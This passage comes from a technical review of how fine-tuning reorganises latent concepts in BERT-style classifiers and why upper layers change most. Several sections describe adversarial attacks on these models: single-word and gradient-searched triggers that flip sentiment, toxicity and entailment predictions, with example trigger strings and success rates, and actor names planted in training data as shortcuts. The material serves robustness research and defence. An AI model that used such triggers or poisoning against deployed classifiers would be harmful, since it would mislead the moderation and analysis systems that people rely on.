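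The word-meaning reading may fit other layers and tasks better. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* follows one negative review through RoBERTa. At layer 0, the most influential word is in a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster contains negative adjectives and adverbs, and at layer 12 it contains the classification tokens of similar reviews. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model first groups words by their own sentiment and later by the sentiment of the sentence. The hate-speech concept of racial slurs also fits the word-meaning reading, since slurs are strong evidence of toxicity wherever they occur.

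The same researchers also tested removing concepts, but the results do not settle the question. For each prediction, they averaged the vectors of the most influential concept and subtracted the average from RoBERTa's final classification vector. This changed 44% of predictions on film reviews, 46% on toxic comments and 9% on MNLI, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 1%. But a random direction in 768 dimensions has almost no overlap with the direction that separates the classes. If all positive concepts lie on the same side of the space, subtracting the average of almost any of them could have a large effect. A better control would subtract a different concept of the same class. Garg and colleagues made a similar comparison with their codebook concepts.

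The most direct test would use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The film is superb" and "The film is dreadful", and compare the vectors for "film". If the vector belongs to a positive concept in the first sentence and a negative concept in the second, the sentence's label must be responsible, because the word and its position are the same. Sentences that the model misclassifies would show whether a word's concept matches the true label or the model's prediction. Durrani and colleagues clustered the training data, on which a fine-tuned model makes few mistakes, so these two explanations are hard to tell apart in their results.

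An even cleaner test would be to label reviews "positive" or "negative" at random and fine-tune the model until it had memorised the labels. No word's meaning would then indicate a class, so any polarised concepts that still formed in the upper layers could only reflect the labels of whole sentences.

### Long directions in the latent space

On either reading, polarised concepts form only if the gap between positive and negative reviews is wider than the gaps between different kinds of words.

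In their study of sentence similarity, Rajaee and Pilehvar also examined how evenly BERT's vectors spread out before and after fine-tuning. An even spread in all directions is called isotropy. They measured it as

$$I = \frac{\min_u F(u)}{\max_u F(u)}, \qquad F(u) = \sum_i e^{u \cdot w_i},$$

where the w are the vectors and u runs over the principal directions of the space. A value of 1 means a perfectly even spread, and a value near 0 means that the vectors extend much further in some directions than in others.

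Fine-tuning raised BERT's score from 0.00001 to 0.004, so the space became slightly more even but remained extremely stretched. After the researchers removed the 12 strongest directions, the base model scored 0.59 and the fine-tuned model only 0.22. This means the base model's space was stretched mostly along those few directions, while the fine-tuned model's space was also stretched along others.

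Rajaee and Pilehvar also tested whether a vector's cluster contained useful information. They divided the vectors into 27 clusters and moved the centre of each cluster to zero, which removes the differences between the clusters' average positions. The base model's correlation with human ratings rose by 13.6 points, but the fine-tuned model's fell by 4.3. These differences had therefore hurt the base model's performance but helped the fine-tuned model with the task. They link some of the differences in the base model to how common a word is.

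This supports the idea that fine-tuning reorganises the space's main groups around the task. However, sentence similarity has no output classes, so the study could not look for polarised concepts. The effect on isotropy also varies between tasks. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) used a similar measure and found that isotropy fell on every dataset after BERT learned to classify users' requests.

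### Code models

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern extends beyond ordinary language to programming code. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, an encoder for code, on three tasks: labeling each token with its grammatical role, detecting programs that will not compile, and identifying the programming language. They then used k-means to divide the last layer's vectors into 350 clusters and counted those that matched a simple pattern.

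| Measure | Base model | Grammatical roles | Compile errors | Programming language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a shared prefix | 32.9% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 12.3% |
| Clusters with a shared suffix | 30.6% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 9.4% |
| Clusters without a matching grammatical tag | 36 | 12 | 58 | 77 |

The first task labels every token, and training on it made grammatical groups clearer, as when Durrani and colleagues trained BERT to tag parts of speech. The other two tasks give one label to a whole program, and training on them made grammatical groups less clear. Identifying the programming language had the larger effect and also broke up most of the groups based on spelling. A few distinctive tokens are often enough to identify a language, while a compile error may depend on how distant parts of a program fit together. Film reviews and MNLI differ in a similar way.

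However, the study does not show that the new clusters are polarised, because Sharma and colleagues did not check how many came from programs in a single language. They report that many untagged clusters seemed to capture patterns shared across languages, which would count against the sentence-label reading. But their text gives two or three such clusters, while their table gives 77. The comparison also seems to involve different code, since the tags for the third task come from six programming languages and greatly outnumber those for the other models. Some of the change could therefore come from the code rather than from fine-tuning.

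### Sentiment in generative models

Generative models can represent positive and negative reviews differently without any fine-tuning on sentiment. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while leaving the model unchanged. On two sets of film reviews, including SST-2, the classifiers' accuracy was competitive with that of models fine-tuned for the task.

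*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that sentiment information is available in the early layers of four diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually restoring corrupted or masked tokens. Linear probes for sentiment were already 81 to 89% accurate at layer 0. Accuracy peaked at about 98% well before the last layer in the two larger models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters, but never rose above 85% in the two smaller ones.

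Whether the model can use this information is a separate matter. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, studied models that classify a text after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. The model's answer depends on the vector h at the last position. To choose between "positive" and "negative", the output layer compares

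$$h \cdot e_{\text{pos}} \quad\text{with}\quad h \cdot e_{\text{neg}},$$

where each e is the output vector for that word. The choice therefore depends only on how far h extends along the direction e_pos − e_neg. Separability is the highest accuracy that any single direction could achieve, so the model's own accuracy cannot exceed it. Alignment measures how closely the direction that best separates the classes matches the one that the output layer uses.

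In Llama-2-70B, averaged over six datasets, separability rose in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment rose sharply only in later layers. Adding worked examples to the prompt greatly improved alignment but had little effect on separability. So the model mostly separated the classes without the examples, and the examples helped it express the difference in its answer. Three of the six datasets were inference tasks like MNLI, but the averages do not show how well the pattern holds for these alone.

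Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, found the same order in Llama-3-8B on SST-2. Separability peaked in the early-to-middle layers, and alignment sharpened only in the final ones. They also averaged the change that worked examples make to the model's vectors and added this average to the vectors for prompts without examples. Accuracy reached about 86%, compared with about 95% when the prompt contained the examples. Since they added the same vector for every review, the information about which reviews were positive must already have been in the original vectors.

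These results suggest that fine-tuning may partly strengthen a distinction that the base model already makes. A base model could represent sentiment well enough for a probe to find it, but too weakly to shape the clusters. Fine-tuning would then widen the gap between positive and negative sentiment until it dominated the distances between representations. A prompt can produce something similar. In the prompted Llama-2 model, class-based clusters became common between layers 8 and 16 and made up 67% of all clusters in the last layer. But this evidence comes from the last token of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer, not from the words of the review.

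Even a perfect separation may depend on something other than the class. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model, and the vectors for each kind formed a clearly separate group. The researchers traced the whole effect to differences in how the tasks were formatted. Film reviews all have much the same format, but the hate-speech posts were collected by searching for abusive terms, and a few words are much more common in some classes than in others. A toxic concept could therefore reflect those words as much as a judgement that the post is hateful.

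## Using polarised concepts to flip a classifier's decision

Adding a word from a positive concept to a negative review might make a classifier call the review positive. Researchers call a word added for this purpose a trigger. Durrani and colleagues took triggers from their polarised concepts and flipped up to 91.5% of predictions in one model. They concluded that the models are fragile and rely heavily on single words. But they reported no comparison with other words, and some of the triggers may have changed the correct label as well as the prediction.

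### Flipping accuracy

Let C be a positive concept and S a set of sentences that the model predicts to be negative. Durrani and colleagues put each word of C in front of each sentence in S, one word at a time, and count how often the prediction changes:

$$F(C, S) = \frac{1}{|C|\,|S|} \sum_{w \in C} \sum_{s \in S} \gamma(w, s),$$

where γ(w, s) is 1 if the model now predicts "positive" and 0 otherwise. Ten words and 50 sentences make 500 trials. If 210 of them change the prediction, the flipping accuracy is 210/500, or 42%.

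The study reports only averages, so it is unclear whether whole concepts work as triggers or only a few words in them. An average of 42% could mean that each of the ten words flips 21 of the 50 sentences. It could also mean that four words flip all 50, a fifth flips ten, and the other five flip none.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the polarised concepts in each of the last three layers.
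2. Compute the flipping accuracy of each concept on a small held-out set.
3. Keep the five best concepts for each class.
4. Measure the average flipping accuracy of these five on the test set.

Durrani and colleagues choose the concepts on one set and test them on another, which guards against picking concepts that scored well by chance. But they report only the top five, so the results describe the strongest concepts rather than typical ones. Neutral words in a positive concept, such as "film", should have little effect in front of a negative review. The ranking would discard concepts full of such words and keep those whose words suggest a class wherever they occur. Held-out scores for all the polarised concepts would show how many there are of each kind.

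### Results by model and direction

The table gives flipping accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Direction | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | positive to negative | 43.6 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| | negative to positive | 41.0 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, sentiment | positive to negative | 42.8 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| | negative to positive | 29.7 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
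| ALBERT, sentiment | positive to negative | 69.2 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| | negative to positive | 69.6 | 74.2 | 70.9 |
| BERT, hate speech | non-toxic to toxic | 65.2 | 41.5 | 59.3 |
| | toxic to non-toxic | 11.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, hate speech | non-toxic to toxic | 57.7 | 69.0 | 38.9 |
| | toxic to non-toxic | 7.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| ALBERT, hate speech | non-toxic to toxic | 84.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |
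| | toxic to non-toxic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The layer only supplies the word list. The trigger enters at the input and passes through the whole model, so a high figure for layer 12 does not show that layer 12 causes the flip.

XLM-RoBERTa's sentiment predictions flip more easily towards negative than towards positive. A general tendency to predict "negative" is not enough to explain this, because BERT labelled an even larger share of random sentences negative, but its predictions flip about equally in both directions.

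ALBERT has the highest figures, apart from its zeros for toxic posts. Durrani and colleagues conclude that it relies on lexical cues more than the other models do. The figures could also be high because ALBERT has smaller margins, meaning that its scores are closer to the boundary between the classes. Suppose five sentences have margins of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a trigger shifts every score by 2.5 towards the boundary. It flips two of the five, or 40%. In a model with half those margins, the same shift flips four, or 80%. Two models can therefore differ this much even if a word has the same effect on their scores. Testing random words as triggers would help to separate the two explanations, since they too would flip more sentences in a model with smaller margins.

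### Why harmless posts flip more easily than abusive ones

Toxic words flipped the predicted label of 39 to 92% of non-toxic posts, but non-toxic words flipped the label of at most 11% of toxic posts. This is largely because a post counts as toxic if any part of it is abusive, so one abusive word can be enough, while a harmless word leaves the existing abuse in place. A classifier that had learned the task perfectly would show the same asymmetry. Flips are more balanced for sentiment because praise and criticism can outweigh each other.

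A text can contain an abusive word without being abusive. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, has a separate error category for non-hateful uses of slurs or profanity that a service flags as hate speech. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests this distinction on misogynistic posts in mixed Hindi and English. It pairs texts that use a slur as abuse with texts that condemn such abuse, and masks the slur so that only the surrounding words can distinguish them. The best of several simple word-based classifiers got about one pair in five wrong.

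Such pairs would make a stricter test of the 2022 models. A classifier is wrong to label a post toxic because it quotes a slur in order to condemn it. In the flipping experiment, however, the slur appears alone at the front of the post, with nothing to mark it as a quotation, so "toxic" is probably the right label.

### From flipped predictions to fragile models

The argument of Durrani and colleagues has three steps:

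1. Words from polarised concepts flip many predictions.
2. The model therefore relies on single words to make its predictions.
3. It is therefore fragile, and may not have learned the actual task.

The table supports the claim that these words flip predictions, but it doesn't show that they are special. Any word in front of a sentence makes the input slightly odd and may change a close decision. If random words flipped 5% of sentences, most of BERT's 42% would be due to the choice of words. If they flipped 30%, much less of it would be. Four comparisons would help:

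| Words to add | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Random words of similar frequency | how often any added word changes the prediction |
| Words from neutral concepts in the same layer | whether polarised concepts are a better source than other clusters |
| Sentiment words from a dictionary | whether clustering finds triggers that a dictionary would miss |
| Words that occur mostly in one class of the training data | whether counting words works as well as clustering |

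The study reports none of them. The nearest evidence comes from research that searches for triggers directly.

### Triggers found by gradient search

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of words that push a model towards a chosen class whatever text follows. For a trigger t, an input x and a target class ỹ, they minimise the average loss

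$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big],$$

where f(t; x) is the model's output for the input with the trigger in front. The search starts with a dummy trigger such as "the the the". For each position, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the current word's input vector e. It then estimates how much the loss would change if another word, with vector e′, took its place:

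$$(e' - e)^{T}\, \nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}.$$

The algorithm tries the words with the lowest estimates, keeps those that reduce the loss most, and repeats. It needs access to the model's weights but doesn't need clusters.

Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, using the earlier team's code, and added simpler comparisons. Both studies used reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. The table shows accuracy on positive reviews. The last column gives the minimum share of correctly classified reviews that must have flipped to produce the drop in accuracy.

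| Trigger | Study | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flipped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad bad bad" | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 37.8% | 58% |
| Frequent words in negative reviews ("bad", "much", "characters") | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 38.1% | 58% |
| Gradient search ("sucks lifeless lifeless") | Arockiaraj and colleagues | 91.0% | 8.6% | 91% |
| Gradient search without sentiment words ("zoning tapping fiennes") | Wallace and colleagues | 86.2% | 29.1% | 66% |
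| The same search, one word only | Wallace and colleagues | 86.2% | 46% | 47% |

Anyone could think of "bad bad bad" without looking inside a model. It has three words instead of one and was used against a different classifier, so it can't serve as a baseline for BERT. But it makes it plausible that words from a dictionary would work as well as words from the clusters. Arockiaraj and colleagues also list a "random" trigger, "pointless sooooo lifeless", which cut accuracy to 11.3%. They chose it from a random sample by its effect on the loss, so it isn't a control.

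The best single word from the gradient search flipped at least 47% of correctly classified positive reviews, close to the 41 to 44% for BERT. But the gradient search targeted an older type of network, and the BERT figure is an average over all the words in five concepts, not the result for the best word.

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SNLI, an older dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions. As with toxicity, one direction was much harder than the other. The best triggers for flipping contradictions to entailment lowered accuracy on contradictions by only about 8 to 19 points on average. The researchers suspect that the models associate entailment with words that the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

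Many of these triggers are also easy to find by counting. Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often a word w and a label y occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

"Nobody" has the highest score for contradiction in SNLI. Adding other high-scoring words, such as "no" or "tv", reduced one model's accuracy on entailments to about 2%. Durrani and colleagues found no polarised concepts for MNLI, so they had no triggers to test. The absence of polarised concepts is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from single-word triggers.

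### Whether the correct label changes

A flip is an error only if the correct label stays the same. A reader who sees "awful" in front of "a warm and funny film about growing old" may no longer be sure that the review is positive. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding sentiment words, and they call "amazing" in front of a negative review a degenerate trigger. Durrani and colleagues report no such filter and did not ask people to label the altered sentences.

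Having readers relabel a sample would show how many of the changed predictions are errors. If a model changed its prediction in 42% of trials and readers changed their judgement in 30%, the model would be wrong in at least 12% of trials. The share of errors could be very small for toxic triggers, because adding a slur to a harmless post usually does make it offensive.

### Whether the model relies on single words

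Adding a word to a text shows how sensitive a model is to that word, but not whether the model relied on such words for its original predictions. To test this, researchers can remove a feature from a text and see whether the prediction weakens.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this test. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and a statistical filter keeps those associated with a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their correct label. The effect is

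$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text}),$$

where y is the label associated with the pattern. A clearly negative value means that the classifier was using the pattern.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns found in MNLI, including negation and overlapping words, and RoBERTa used six. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the usual odds of being a contradiction, but neither model depended on this pattern. A strong association in the data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses it.

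For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested five word patterns in SST-2 and eight in another set of film reviews. BERT depended on none of them, and the average change in probability was below one percentage point. They expected this because sentiment words express what the label measures. The result is evidence against calling such words shortcuts, but it does not show that BERT ignores them. To remove "wonderful" and keep a review positive, the rewriter has to leave or add other praise. The test can therefore show that no particular word is essential, but not that the model uses more than a list of positive and negative words. They also ran the sentiment tests only once, on one model.

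### Neutral words that become triggers

Words that should not affect the label provide stronger evidence of fragility. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered a set of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on these reviews, then gave it single words and looked at each word's nearest neighbours in the last layer. The neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

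On a measure of how far the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours shifts, "movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film" scored 0.03 in both cases, so the change did not spread to a near-synonym. The model saw each word alone, so a surrounding sentence cannot explain the change. The vectors for polarised concepts come from words in full sentences, so context could affect them.

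The same thing happens without deliberate filtering. In SST-2, 92% of the training examples that mention "Spielberg" are positive, and after fine-tuning the name's neighbours included "exquisite" and "remarkable". After fine-tuning on a set of online comments, "Canada" moved from near the names of other countries to near insults.

Whole topics can have a similar effect. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares a classifier's accuracy on texts with and without a given topic. Its measure subtracts the topic's effect on accuracy for negative texts from its effect for positive texts, so a score above zero means the topic pushes predictions towards "positive". After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 12.1 for music. Removing the negative reviews about music from the training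 data should have increased the bias, but the score fell to 8.3. For colour in shoe reviews, a similar change raised the score from 1.4 to 15.0. The score therefore doesn't reliably follow the balance of the training data.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, included the control that the 2022 study lacks. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative reviews, in 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name inserted and 63.5% with the name from the negative training reviews. Both conditions insert a name, so the difference of almost 20 points comes from what the model learned about that particular name.

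The training loss helps explain why classifiers settle on such cues. When the model gives the correct label probability p, the gradient on that label's score has size 1 − p, so it shrinks from 0.4 at p = 0.6 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how, once a cue fits most examples, their loss flattens and further training on them does little to teach the model anything better. The model then tends to overfit the few examples that the cue gets wrong.

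### Do the clusters matter, or only the words?

The flipping experiment uses the clusters only to choose words. The same word lists taken from a dictionary would give the same results, so the experiment cannot show that the model's decision depends on how the upper layers group the words.

Triggers can also work without any regrouping. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted actors' names in reviews but froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear classifier on top, so the model's representations did not change. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 18.6 points.

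However, regrouping may make the problem worse. Chew and colleagues compared accuracy on reviews that follow the planted pattern with accuracy on unfiltered reviews that contain a planted word. The gap was 42.4 points after full fine-tuning and 12.2 points when they froze RoBERTa's weights.

A direct test would compare words inside polarised concepts with words outside them that have equally strong sentiment scores in a dictionary. If the words inside flipped more predictions, cluster membership would help to predict which words are triggers, beyond what sentiment strength predicts. This would not show that the internal vectors cause the flips. To show that, researchers have to change the vectors. Eshuijs and colleagues did this for the planted names by copying selected internal signals from a review with the misleading name into the same review with a random name. The copied signals, which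 ran from the first layer's feed-forward network through a few attention heads in later layers, reproduced 57% of the loss in accuracy on positive reviews.

### Remedies

Chew and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the base model. One version adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2,$$

where θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning. On Amazon reviews from the unfiltered data that contain a planted word, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 91.3%. Freezing the weights and training a set of added input vectors raised it to 92.9%, close to the 95.6% of a model trained on unfiltered reviews. The method assumes that the base model does not already contain the unwanted association.

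Grunenwald and colleagues tried invariant risk minimisation, which needs training data in several parts where the cue differs in strength. In their experiment, the actor's name always matched the label in one part and matched it 85% of the time in the other. The method minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e + \lambda \big\lVert \nabla_{w=1} R^e(w) \big\rVert^2 \Big],$$

where Rᵉ is the loss on part e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w multiplies all of the model's scores. The penalty is large if making the model more or less confident would reduce the loss on a part. A model that relies on the name should be more confident where the name is always right, so no single level of confidence suits both parts. With a strong penalty, the drop caused by misleading names shrank from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. Part of the improvement may come from opposite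 effects in the two classes that cancel out. A weaker penalty reduced the drop only to 14.6 points and did not lower accuracy.

Retraining only the output layer can help if the representations already contain the information needed for a better decision. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's output layer for toxicity classification on data balanced across the patterns they had found. Its accuracy on the worst combination of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The same method did not help on MNLI, where modelling the shortcut separately during training worked better.

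Eshuijs and colleagues instead switched off the attention heads that responded to the planted names. This cut the average effect of a misleading name from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. The method worked for names the researchers had planted themselves. They warn that later heads can sometimes compensate for those switched off.

Training on the triggers themselves is simpler but gave weaker protection. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between searching for new triggers and retraining the classifier on reviews that contained them. After 100 rounds, accuracy under attack on negative reviews had risen to 48.8%, from 3.0% according to their results table or 12% according to their abstract. A new search could still find triggers that made the classifier wrong about half the time.

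## Why the upper layers change most

Fine-tuning could change the upper layers most because of what they contain. If the lower layers hold general information about words and the upper layers hold information closer to the model's output, a new task can reuse the lower layers but needs different upper ones. It could also be that the upper layers get larger updates in training because they are nearer the loss, whatever they contain.

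The first explanation is older than BERT. Billa cites a 2014 study by Yosinski and colleagues, who found that the early layers of image networks learn general features and the later layers learn more task-specific ones. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) reports that later layers changed faster than earlier ones in image networks that learned several tasks in turn. Neither result distinguishes between the two explanations, because the later layers of an image network are also nearer the loss.

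At each layer of BERT, Billa removed the direction that best separates positive from negative film reviews, then measured how much closer this brought pairs of near-identical sentences that differ in sentiment. The distance between the paired sentences fell by about 3% in layers 3 and 6 and about 7% in layers 9 and 11. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Sentiment therefore seems to matter more in BERT's upper layers, though the effect is small everywhere.

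### How distance from the loss could produce the pattern

Training calculates gradients from the output downwards. Let $h_\ell$ be the vectors that layer ℓ computes, $W_\ell$ its weights, and $J_k$ the matrix of derivatives of $h_k$ with respect to $h_{k-1}$. In a model with L layers, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_\ell} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L}\; J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}\; \frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial W_\ell}.$$

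In a 12-layer model, the gradient for layer 1 passes through eleven J matrices, while the gradient for the top layer passes through none. If each matrix shrinks the gradient by a fifth, layer 1 receives 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, of the gradient at the top. With plain gradient descent, the top layer's weights would then change almost 12 times as much as layer 1's, even if all the layers held equally useful information.

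Whether gradients really shrink on the way down depends partly on layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector to a standard spread. BERT applies it after adding a block's output to the old vector. GPT and Llama models apply it to the block's input and leave the sum alone. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, write the derivatives of the two designs, which in simplified form are

$$J_{\text{after}} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I + F'\right), \qquad J_{\text{before}} \approx I + \frac{1}{\sigma}F',$$

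where F′ is the derivative of the block and σ is the spread of the vector before normalisation. In the first design, every layer divides the whole gradient by σ, which tends to exceed 1 during training. In the second, the identity matrix I carries the gradient down undiminished.

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured gradients in small translation models before training. As expected, they grew towards the output when normalization came after each residual connection (Post-LN), and stayed about equal across layers when it came before each sublayer (Pre-LN). But *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) concludes that gradients vanish only in Post-LN decoders, not in encoders such as BERT. It also finds that lower layers get larger gradients in Pre-LN models.

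Results for larger models conflict too. Li and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter Llama models that differed only in normalisation, and the one with the usual Llama design had smaller gradients in its deeper layers. *Taming LLMs by Scaling Learning Rates with Gradient Grouping* (2025) reports larger gradients in the deeper layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

These studies concern models before or during pretraining, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained weights. Lodhi, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *RoSA*, tracked gradients while fine-tuning all of Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions. After 1,100 steps, gradients were larger in layers 8 to 18 than in the layers on either side. Averaged over the first pass through the data, they were weak in layers 20 to 29, though the final layer stayed active. The pattern also depends on the task. *From Parameters to Performance* (2025)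 found that a small Qwen2 model had high gradients in its deeper layers when it learned science questions, but much lower ones when it learned questions that test common misconceptions. Gradients therefore do not always rise steadily towards the output.

Even a large difference in gradients need not produce a large difference in updates. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, whose basic update is

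$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant. If a layer's gradients are all ten times smaller, m and √v both shrink tenfold and the update hardly changes. Updates can still differ between layers, for instance because some layers' gradients point in inconsistent directions from batch to batch and cancel out in m. So the position explanation needs a test that looks at the updates themselves.

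### The depth profile in 15 models

Billa ran such a test in April 2026. The study comprises 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with between about 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most are transformers, but they include Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. Each model trained on several objectives using Wikipedia text:

- its original pretraining task, such as predicting masked words
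- filling in missing spans of text
- SimCSE, which gives two noisy passes over the same sentence similar vectors and pushes other sentences away
- Barlow Twins, which makes two such passes agree while keeping the dimensions of the vectors uncorrelated
- for BERT only, predicting whether one passage follows another

Billa measured how far the representations had moved at seven depths, from 10% of the way up to the final layer, with both CKA and Procrustes distance. A straight line through the seven values gives the slope α:

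$$\Delta(d) = \alpha d + \beta,$$

where d is the relative depth and Δ the amount of change. A slope of 0.265 in Procrustes distance means that the fitted change grows by 0.265 between the input and the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with standard training. The exception was a run that trained CodeGen, a model for program code, on Barlow Twins with its normalisation weights frozen. All 12 standard runs on six larger models also had positive slopes. For next-token prediction, the slope stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 across OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

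The design of 76 of the 190 runs favoured this result. In 38 of them, the bottom half of the layers stayed frozen, and in the other 38 the learning rate fell by 5% per layer from top to bottom. The result still holds in 113 of the remaining 114 runs. In BERT's masked-word training, using the same learning rate for every layer gives a slope of about 0.257 instead of 0.265, so the lower rates had little effect there.

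A positive slope does not always mean that the top layer changed most. The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open decoder models, had a slope of 0.418 after training on SimCSE. But its Procrustes distance was about 1.1 to 1.2 in the layers between 40% and 90% of the way up, and only 0.57 in the final layer.

### Giving every layer the same update

To remove differences in update size, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step. If AdamW proposes the change ΔW to a layer with weights W, the equal-step control replaces it with

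$$\Delta W_{\text{equal}} = 0.001 \cdot \frac{\lVert W \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}\, \Delta W.$$

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of its weight norm per step, in the direction of its AdamW update. If the slope were caused entirely by larger updates near the output, it should disappear.

Billa applied the control to five models. Each cell gives the Procrustes slope under standard training, then under equal steps.

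| Model | Blocks | Pretraining task | Missing spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125M | sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160M | parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
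| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The two types of block differ in how they combine attention with the feed-forward network (FFN). Leaving out normalisation, a sequential block computes

$$a = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h' = a + \mathrm{FFN}(a),$$

so the feed-forward network works on the result of attention. A parallel block feeds the same vector to both and adds up the results:

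$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h) + \mathrm{FFN}(h).$$

Billa finds that the slope survives in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel blocks, not counting Pythia's slope of 0.018 on missing spans as surviving. Billa does count it in a separate comparison of objectives, where the slope survives in 7 of 8 cases for next-token prediction and missing spans, and 2 of 8 for SimCSE and Barlow Twins, across the four decoders. The objective therefore seems to matter at least as much as the block type. BERT, the only encoder in the table, also accounts for 4 of the 10 sequential cases in which the slope survives.

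The difference between block types did not last at larger sizes. On next-token prediction under equal steps, OPT's slope fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion, while Pythia's rose from 0.000 at 160 million to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. Billa says the gap narrowed, but Pythia's slope also became the larger of the two. The trend is uncertain because it rests on one run per model and only two sizes. Pythia and OPT also differ in their training data, so isolating the effect of block type would require models that differ only in their blocks.

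### Reading one row in full

The slopes hide much of what the control did. The table below gives the Procrustes distances behind the first column for BERT and Pythia.

| Relative depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 | 0.265 |
| BERT, equal steps | 0.292 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.512 | 0.238 |
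| Pythia, standard | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.160 | 0.278 | 0.131 |
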